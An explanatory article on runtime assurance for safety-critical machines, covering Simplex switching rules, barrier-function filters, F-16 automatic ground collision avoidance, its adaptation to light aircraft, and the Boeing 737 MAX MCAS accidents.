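### The last moment to brake

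A machine can be within all its limits and already be certain to break one. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but that state is not recoverable because a crash is now certain.

The delivery robot that Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built for *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* has a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Suppose a similar robot is heading for a wall at that speed, and its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 1 m/s every second.

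- During the reaction time, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m.
- Braking to a stop takes 1.5 seconds at an average speed of 0.75 m/s, so the robot travels another 1.125 m.
- In total it needs 0.75 + 1.125 = 1.875 m.

For speed v, reaction time t and braking rate b, the general formula is

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2b).

If the decision module waited until the robot was 1 m from the wall, the robot would have only 0.25 m left when the brakes began to work and would hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

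Switching at exactly 1.875 m would also be too late, because the decision module only checks at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second. If the robot is 1.88 m from the wall at one check and the module doesn't switch, the robot will be 1.73 m away at the next, too close to stop in time. The switching distance therefore has to include the distance the robot can travel in one control period, which is 0.15 m at 1.5 m/s, making it 1.875 + 0.15 = 2.025 m. With one check a second, it would be 3.375 m.

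A slower robot can need a larger extra margin, because it can still speed up before the next check. At 1 m/s the robot needs 1 m to stop. If the advanced controller can accelerate it by 1 m/s every second, it could travel 0.105 m in the next tenth of a second and reach 1.1 m/s, and it would then need 1.155 m to stop. The switching distance is the sum of these two distances, 1.26 m, so the extra margin is 0.26 m.

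All these figures assume that the baseline controller can only brake. If it could also steer around the wall, more states would be recoverable. Finding the recoverable states is therefore a key step in designing the switch, as Yang, Islam and colleagues point out in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. Engineers can calculate these states in advance, which makes the check quick, but for complicated machines the calculation usually misses many recoverable states. The decision module can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre at each check. This works better when the surroundings change, but predictions tend to become less accurate the further ahead they go.

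### Standards and proofs for unmanned aircraft

F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM International, covers runtime assurance in aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe its first version as the first ASTM standard for using the method in unmanned aircraft. Developers thoroughly verify the monitor, the decision logic and the backup so that an aircraft can use a complex function that could not pass certification by itself. The first version was based on Simplex, and the second, from 2021, also allows designs that modify commands.

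F3269 allows for several backups, each responsible for a different danger. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground, collide with another aircraft and enter a no-fly zone all at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe one existing design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. A single system that considers all the dangers together might find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

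NASA has published its own guidance on runtime assurance, and researchers at its Langley centre have developed a way to prove that particular Simplex designs are safe. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, use a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They treat the advanced controller as a black box with a few known limits, such as a top speed. To prove a design safe, an engineer has to show that:

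- the aircraft starts in a safe state, and either passes the switching test or is in a state that the backup can handle;
- while the advanced controller is in charge, the aircraft stays safe between checks, and if it fails a check, the backup can still handle the situation;
- once the backup takes over, it keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it flies.

In one of their examples, an unmanned aircraft meets another coming straight towards it and has to move sideways. Let D be the required separation, A the sideways acceleration, V the top speed of each aircraft and τ the longest time between checks. Moving sideways by D takes √(2D/A) seconds, during which the aircraft approach each other at up to 2V. The backup therefore has to take over when the distance between them falls to

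D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

This distance is about 373 m for a separation of 50 m, a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², a top speed of 20 m/s and one check a second. Each additional second between checks would add 40 m. In another example, where one aircraft follows another, trying to prove the design safe showed that the designers had to require a maximum time between checks. The proofs cover only the situations in the model, so the result for the head-on encounter does not apply if the other aircraft also swerves.

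In a third example, an aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. If it leaves an inner circle, the backup turns it around and flies it back to the centre. The band between the two circles must be wide enough for the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the widest turn. With a top speed of 20 m/s, a turning radius of 50 m and one check a second, the band must be at least 120 m wide. In an airspace with a radius of 500 m, the advanced controller could then use only 58% of the area.

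### Checking the plan instead of the backup

Verifying a backup controller in advance can be very difficult, particularly for machines with complicated equations of motion. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. In its design, the backup controller proposes a whole plan, which begins with the advanced controller's next command and must end in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as a car being parked or aircraft flying in separate circles. The decision module simulates the plan and, if it is safe throughout, stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the plan it stored earlier.

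The backup can make mistakes without causing an accident, because the machine always has a plan that has passed the check. It needs one such plan at the start, and for robots that started at rest, Mehmood and colleagues used a plan to stay still.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, on what they call transparency. The advanced controller stays in control throughout if three conditions hold: it only proposes commands that leave a way to recover, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. In practice, the backup may fail to find a safe plan that exists, and the decision module will then intervene unnecessarily.

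The researchers tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots on a circle had to cross to the opposite side, using controllers they had deliberately weakened. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected proposed plans ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and the closest two came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the minimum of 1.7. In a separate test with seven robots and uncertain measurements or movements, calculating all the positions the robots might reach took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 300 milliseconds between commands.

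In the second simulation, F-16 aircraft flew towards each other across a large circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues compared using these networks directly with using them inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
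|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much longer detours. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

A margin of half a foot is possible only because the decision module predicted the flights with the same model that was used to simulate the real aircraft. Computing time could also be a problem, because the simulation ran only about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. Slow checks would make the system follow old plans more often, but would not make it unsafe.

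### Altering the command as little as possible

A Simplex system leaves the advanced controller alone until the last moment and then replaces it completely. A filter based on a control barrier function instead makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the machine safe. The barrier function, h, is a number that is positive in the safe states and zero at their boundary. The filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

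rate of change of h ≥ −kh,

where the designer chooses the constant k. Of all the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter selects the one closest to the command the advanced controller proposed.

The delivery robot can show how this works if its brakes act at once, which keeps the algebra short. At distance d from the wall and speed v, it can stop in time if v²/2 is no more than d, so a suitable barrier function is h = 2d − v². If the robot accelerates at rate a, then h changes at a rate of −2v − 2va. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

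a ≤ k(2d − v²)/(2v) − 1.

With v = 1.5 m/s and k = 1, the robot may accelerate when it is 4 m from the wall. At 2.625 m it may keep its speed but not increase it, at 2 m it has to brake at about 0.42 m/s², and at 1.125 m it has to brake as hard as it can. With a larger k, the robot would start braking later and brake harder. Hobbs and colleagues compared both methods on a similar problem and found that the barrier filters were slightly more cautious than Simplex.

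The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people can use over the internet, relies on this kind of filter. Users submit programs to control a group of small robots. Checking every program beforehand would take the staff too long, so the laboratory runs them unchecked and uses the filter to adjust commands that would make robots collide.

Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is difficult, and sometimes no available command satisfies all the constraints, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend also having a backup controller. They say barrier filters behave more smoothly than Simplex switches. Jäger and colleagues object that near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jitter and wears out the motors. Both may be right, because Hobbs and colleagues compared the two in an idealised simulation without such disturbances.

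In reinforcement learning, where a controller, or "policy", learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers usually call the safety filter a "shield". Designers can penalise dangerous actions, but a penalty only discourages them, while a shield blocks or replaces them, both in training and afterwards. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as enforcing rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. One such rule could be that a lift never moves while its doors are open. How best to use a shield in training remains an open question. A policy trained with a shield may not have learned to avoid the danger itself, so removing the shield later could be risky.

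### Handing control back

After the baseline controller takes over, the system needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" systems, which return control as soon as the switching condition no longer applies, from "latched" ones, which wait for a separate release condition. An unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly. For example, a robot that slows down needs less room to stop, so it may soon be in a recoverable state again. The advanced controller then speeds the robot up, and the baseline controller has to take over again.

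Jäger and colleagues avoid this by returning control only when the robot is well inside the region where the backup keeps it stable. A system can also return control after a fixed period or when a human operator decides to. In the head-on encounter that Slagel and colleagues analysed, the advanced controller can take over again once the other aircraft has passed and is behind by more than the required separation. For designs like this, their framework also requires a proof that the aircraft passes the original switching test whenever the system returns control.

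### When the assumptions are wrong

The safety argument for Simplex holds only if the decision module has the right measurements, predicts the machine's behaviour correctly and makes its checks on time. The delivery robot's decision module lets it continue at top speed as long as the measured distance to the wall is at least 2.025 m. The table shows how far short of its required stopping distance the robot could be if each condition failed.

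| Problem | Shortfall in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A wet floor reduces braking from 1 to 0.7 m/s² | 0.48 m |
| The sensor overestimates distance by 10% | 0.18 m |
| One check comes 0.2 seconds late | 0.30 m |

In the wet-floor case, the robot would hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s, even though the decision module and the baseline controller both worked exactly as designed. To estimate a real system's miss rate, an assessor must know how often problems like these occur, and testing for very rare ones has the same limits as testing a reactor trip system.

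Some of the assumptions concern the computer. If the advanced controller gets stuck in a loop and uses all the processor's time, the backup may never run. Sha and colleagues suggested giving the trusted software higher priority, and Mehmood and colleagues suggested running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware.

Engineers can allow for errors in the model by checking every state the machine might reach, given limits on those errors. This range of states can grow quickly as they predict further ahead. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a monitor that estimates how uncertain the machine's behaviour has become and can trigger the switch to the backup, so the system can respond to some physical failures as well as software faults.

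Jäger and colleagues tested whether their switching rule depended on an accurate model. In a simulation that used the same equations as their safety analysis, predicting one control period ahead was enough. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the decision module had to predict when the robot's movements didn't match those equations. Experiments confirmed that the real robot needed a prediction time close to the one found in the simulator.

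### What caution costs

To allow for wet floors, a designer could assume that the robot can never brake harder than 0.5 m/s². The switching distance at top speed would rise from 2.025 to 3.15 m. If there were always someone 2 m ahead, as in a busy corridor, the robot's steady speed would fall from 1.49 to 1.15 m/s. On a dry floor, it would be almost a quarter slower for no benefit, and many of the decision module's interventions would be false.

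Much recent work on Simplex tries to reduce this drawback. Jäger and colleagues worked with a robot that has to stay within 1 m of a planned path, like one delivering parcels along a pavement. Whether a backup can steer it back depends on how sharply the path bends. A set of recoverable states that is valid for every bend would be small, so the researchers calculated separate sets for different bends, and the decision module uses only those that apply to the path ahead. They also gave the system several backups with different settings, and the advanced controller stays in charge as long as any of them could recover the robot. The system kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a machine-learning controller was driving. Its checks never took more than 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. However, the robot still has to estimate the bend correctly.

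*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes a method for designing backups that can recover from as many states as possible. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to two systems that use deep learning, points out that engineers still have to design the switching rule separately for each system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds cost and components that can fail, and advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

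In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues tried to make the safety layer of a self-driving car less cautious. In an earlier version, a simple program used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to look for obstacles that the car's neural network had missed. The researchers could prove that it would detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance, provided the sensors worked. But its only response was to stop the car, even for an obstacle in the next lane. The new version uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those further away. Where the driving software allows it, the safety layer can also request a new plan before it brakes.

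The trusted part of the system now relies on the untrusted part. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car remains as safe as before if the network misses an obstacle but gets the lanes right, assuming that obstacles don't move towards the car and that the brakes work. If the network gets both the lanes and the obstacles wrong, the new version is riskier than the old one. For example, if each error has a 50% chance of affecting any part of the system that uses the faulty information, the chance of a dangerous plan is 50% with the old safety layer, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with none. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test system both come from the same neural network and sensors, so a shared cause could make both wrong at once, as it can with the channels of a reactor trip system.

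## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller and an autopilot is the backup. The US Air Force began fitting the system in 2014 to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This happens when pilots become disoriented, concentrate too hard on something else or lose consciousness in a tight turn. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

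Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six earlier warning systems on the F-16 had not changed its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The systems also often warned too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off. Burns's team concluded that a new system would have to fly the recovery itself and almost never do so unnecessarily.

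The programme had stalled earlier because of flawed accident statistics. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme in 2003 and found that the study used against it had not accounted for flying hours. Mapes added flying hours to the accident reports and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults.

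### How a recovery works

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the system repeats these steps:

- It works out the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial sensors.
- It scans the map ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
- It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot began a recovery now.
- If that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot then has control again.

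A steep dive does not trigger the system as long as a recovery would still clear the ground. How much height a recovery needs depends heavily on the dive. An aircraft that dives at an angle γ below the horizon, and pulls up at n g with its wings level and its speed v constant, loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

before it levels out, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 530 knots and 5 g, that is about 95 feet from a 10° dive, 820 feet from a 30° dive and 2,900 feet from a 60° dive. Rolling upright and building up to 5 g use up more height. A system that acted at a fixed height would therefore be too late in steep dives or a constant annoyance in shallow ones, so Burns's team based Auto GCAS on time. The F-22 programme kept the recovery manoeuvres but chose a simple preset altitude instead of the terrain scan.

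The team had pilots fly towards the ground at many angles to find out how late the system could act. The pilots did not want to let their margin fall below about 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS takes over when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too little for a pilot to recover unaided. A pilot who has not pulled up by then has probably not noticed the danger, so waiting this long makes an unnecessary takeover less likely.

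*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) reports a consensus that an automatic recovery should be "timely and aggressive", which it defines as using the strongest command allowed and clearing the ground by exactly the safety buffer. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot could still have made a sharper one, so the pilot would see it as needless. Ordinary control barrier filters intervene gradually, so Altunkaya and Ozkol designed one that adapts to the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed to intervene late and forcefully. It recovered a simulated F-16 from 499 of 500 random dives.

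The pilot can end a recovery at any time. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by a journalist who flew in the test aircraft in 1998, describes an early version that also let pilots override the autopilot with the stick. In tests, overriding it in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of feet of height. The engineers then locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, or switch the system off with a paddle on the stick or a firm push. Pulling harder helped the first pilot the operational system saved, who reached 7 g and, according to Air Force Magazine, recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone.

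### Why preventing the crash comes last

Auto GCAS has three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, practise air combat and fly in close formation, and must act only when this is necessary to prevent a crash.
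3. Prevent collisions.

Avoiding needless takeovers, which engineers call "nuisance" activations, ranks above preventing a fatal crash. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version called openGCAS, gives two reasons. Pilots will switch off a system that constantly interferes, so it no longer protects them. Needless pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot, which is one of the causes of these crashes.

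Suppose one version of the system would prevent 98% of crashes but interferes so often that pilots switch it off for half their flying time. Another would prevent only 90%, but pilots always leave it on. If crashes are equally likely at all times, the first version prevents 49% of them and the second prevents 90%. Elkan's threshold rule leaves out the later crashes that happen because false interventions led pilots to switch the system off.

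The order of priorities also means that the system does nothing when it lacks reliable information. If openGCAS cannot verify the aircraft's attitude (its orientation), it inhibits itself. It fails open because an autopilot using the wrong attitude data could pull the aircraft into the ground. The pilot keeps flying while the system is inhibited, which is nearly always safe, but a pilot who loses consciousness during that time has no protection.

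A safety system can keep running after it loses one sensor. When the 1998 test aircraft flew upside down, its radar altimeter could not measure height above the ground, so the system used altitude from the inertial sensors instead. The system went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, because a landing aircraft is supposed to approach the ground.

### Test flights and rescues

The 1998 tests comprised 29 flights and more than 350 manoeuvres, and checked for both needless takeovers and failures to take over. Pilots tested for needless takeovers by flying ordinary low-level missions. On the journalist's flight, the aircraft flew about 200 feet above the ground at 520 to 560 knots, over power lines and through gaps in the mountains, with no needless takeovers. Pilots tested for failures to take over by diving at the ground and at mountainsides. In one demonstration, the test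 pilot imitated a loss of consciousness by relaxing in a steeply banked turn at 20,250 feet. The nose dropped until the aircraft was diving at 55° and about 530 knots, and the system took over at around 12,200 feet. For safety, the crew had set the limit at 6,000 feet above the ground, and the aircraft recovered 280 feet above that limit.

A larger programme followed, ending in 2010. Official counts of its automatic recoveries differ: Fabara gives more than 2,000, Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 1,600, and Shapiro gives 1,670 on 103 flights, with no failures. Under the 3/p rule used for reactor trip systems, 1,670 successes would support a failure rate below about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence, for dives like those in the tests.

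Dives in service can differ from test dives, for instance if the terrain map is wrong. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data caused nearly all the serious faults that engineers first found in the military versions. The project team included people who had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35.

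The best-known rescue came on May 5, 2016. A trainee from an allied air force lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. The instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, radioed the trainee to recover. Shapiro writes that the trainee was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed at 5 g. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the system or the trainee had recovered the aircraft, and only the recording from the cockpit display showed that it was the system. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, calls it the fourth confirmed save.

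The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives the air force had expected to save over the remaining service life of its F-16s. The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit its F-16s with a system that takes over even when the pilot is unconscious.

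According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 has had no controlled flight into terrain in the more than eight years since the air force installed Auto GCAS. F-16s have still crashed for other reasons. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that investigators attributed that crash to a partial loss of power. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reports that radio traffic suggested a bird strike before a crash in September 2026. Auto GCAS is meant to protect working aircraft and cannot be expected to save one that can no longer climb.

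The published counts include rescues but not needless takeovers, so they can't be used to calculate a false-intervention rate. LeClair and colleagues say that military users expect some needless takeovers because of technical limits and the demands of combat missions. In 2016 the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### What eleven rescues say about the miss rate

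Calculating the miss rate of Auto GCAS requires the number of crashes as well as the number of rescues. If the 11 rescues were the only times the system was needed, the calculation used for reactor tests puts its miss rate below about 24%, with 95% confidence. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Supporting that figure from service experience alone would take about 150 rescues without a miss.

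Even the count of 11 demands depends partly on judgement, since someone has to decide that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That is easy to decide for an unconscious trainee and harder for a pilot who was already pulling up. The system also leaves the pilot unprotected when it is in standby or the pilot has switched it off, even if it works perfectly whenever it is on.

The fall in the crash rate is better evidence that the system helps. The F-16 fleet averaged 2.6 such crashes a year from 1992 to 2004. If the aircraft with Auto GCAS would otherwise have had only one a year, the probability of eight years without any would be e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. Changes in training or missions might explain part of the improvement, but the recordings of individual rescues make it hard to believe that these changes explain all of it.

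### Bringing it to light aircraft

Small private aircraft have far more fatal accidents than airliners. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that automatic ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in small private aircraft, or about 110 deaths a year in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored this work and that of LeClair and colleagues, who propose how regulators could approve such a system.

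A light aircraft cannot climb away at 5 g, but it flies slowly enough to turn away from a hill. The version of the system that Hook and colleagues tested considers a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits until only one of the three would still work, then flies it. Having more escape maneuvers lets the system wait longer, which reduces needless takeovers.

LeClair and colleagues distinguish a nuisance activation, in which the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily, from an erroneous one, caused by something like a fault in the terrain map. They treat the first as a minor failure. The second can be dangerous, because it may steer a safe aircraft towards the ground. They propose these limits:

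| Failure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation while flying continuously at 500 feet over such terrain | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
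| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |

They state the last limit per flight hour in one place, but their argument for it is about the share of attempted recoveries that fail. The second reading makes more sense, since one crash in 1,000 flight hours would be about 100 times the current rate of fatal accidents from all causes. They argue that a recovery system does not have to be perfect, only more likely to succeed than an average pilot with the same few seconds left.

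LeClair and colleagues judge whether the system makes flying safer overall by its risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes crashes it cannot prevent, recoveries that fail and crashes it causes. Private aircraft have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, so a system that prevented 26% of them would prevent about one in 400,000 hours. At the proposed en-route limit, erroneous activations would create a risk of collision four times as often as the system prevented a fatal accident. The system would therefore do more good than harm only if pilots kept at least three quarters of those activations from ending in fatal crashes. For this reason, LeClair and colleagues want clear alerts, a way to disconnect the system immediately, and an automatic standby mode when data on position, altitude or airspeed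 become too inaccurate.

Flight tests cannot show that a system meets these limits. The team flew an experimental version for 61.3 hours and found few nuisance activations. Even if there had been none, that much flying would support only a rate below about one per 20 hours. LeClair and colleagues say that developers also need Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times under randomly chosen conditions.

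Hook and colleagues used that method to look for crashes. They simulated a Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, in 64,493 situations over southern California, and in many of them an autopilot deliberately flew it towards the ground. The system activated in 49,804 runs, and the aircraft crashed in 771 of those, or 1.55%. The researchers discarded one crash in which the system hadn't activated, because the simulation had started too close to the ground. The gate therefore detected almost every danger, and the aircraft crashed because recoveries failed, mostly in mountains and often at low speed. The failure rate is about 15 times the proposed limit, though the researchers chose conditions much harsher than ordinary flying. However, they counted every activation without a crash as a success, including any that were unnecessary.

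To measure needless takeovers, the researchers ran the system on four months of position and speed data broadcast by Cessna 172s near Los Angeles, covering 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. None of these flights had ended in a collision, so nearly every activation was presumably unnecessary. The system would have activated 6,757 times, or twice per flight hour, and at least once in 34% of segments. The reconstruction was imperfect because the researchers had to infer each aircraft's bank angle and ignored the wind. A few activations also seemed justified, such as some during practice emergency landings.

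Most of the activations happened near runways, where pilots descend towards the ground on purpose. The software already ignored threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. In one month's data, this reduced the share of segments with an activation from 60% to 34%, but aircraft lining up to land often triggered the system just outside the rectangle. Hook and colleagues suggest ignoring threats within a set distance of an airfield instead. That would prevent many more needless takeovers but leave pilots without protection on the last part of an approach, including those descending towards a hill by mistake.

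## MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX: a protective function triggered by a false reading

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner that pushes the nose down when the wing appears to meet the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, it did this repeatedly on two aircraft that were in no danger of stalling, because of false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board. A ground collision system that activates in error could likewise steer a safe light aircraft into the ground.

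### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. During design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to counter the tendency, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

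MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels called elevators at the back of the stabilizer. They also adjust, or "trim", the angle of the whole stabilizer so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabilizer is trimmed far enough nose-down, the pilots may not be able to hold the nose up with the column.

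The original version activated when three conditions held:

- The pilots were flying manually, with the autopilot off.
- The flaps, which extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted.
- The measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. It moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds and moved it back once the reading fell below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But MCAS activated again if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches.

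The 2.5-degree limit on MCAS applied to each activation, not to the total. The trim scale runs from 0 (full nose-down) to 17, and one unit is one degree. If the trim starts at 4.6 units and the pilots restore one unit after each activation, the first activation takes it to 2.1, the pilots bring it back to 3.1, the second takes it to 0.6, and the third drives it to 0. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the engineering blog Satcom Guru, argued that repetition gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority.

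### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the first accident, engineers in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the aircraft's left sensor because of earlier faults in the speed and altitude displays. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

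On the next flight, to Jakarta, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and then MCAS. After several activations, the captain used two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They reported some of the faults after landing, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors.

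A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The flaps finished retracting just under two minutes into the flight. MCAS then ran for ten seconds and moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain asked for the flaps again and began trimming the nose up 11 seconds after MCAS started. The pilots did not know that MCAS could not activate while the flaps were out, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The flaps later retracted again without any recorded discussion.

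MCAS then activated 17 times in a little over four minutes, and the pilots trimmed the nose back up each time. Meanwhile, the first officer had spent more than a minute looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which did not cover the stabilizer, and was reading it aloud while an air traffic controller kept giving him new headings. By the NTSB's count, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

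In an emergency directive nine days later, the FAA described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second aircraft took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Seconds after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), describes what happened after the flaps retracted.

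| MCAS activation | Seconds after the first | Effect on the trim | What the crew did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Moved from 4.6 to 2.1 units in 9 seconds | Trimmed up briefly, to 2.3 |
| Second | 22 | Moved nose-down for 7 seconds | Trimmed up for 9 seconds, back to 2.3, then used the cutout switches |
| Third | 43 | None, because the motor was off | Pulled on both control columns |
| Fourth | 201 | Moved from 2.3 to 1 unit in 5 seconds | Pulled, but could not raise the nose |

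The crew identified the right switches within 40 seconds of the first activation. But the switches disconnected the pilots' own electric trim as well as MCAS, and the stabilizer was still more than two units too far nose-down. The pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and reported that it was not working. The aircraft was by then flying at about 340 knots, and at that speed air pressure on the tail makes the wheel very hard to turn.

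After two and a half minutes, the crew switched the motor back on. They pressed the trim switches only briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time. The recordings ended 23 seconds after that, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon, and all 157 people on board died.

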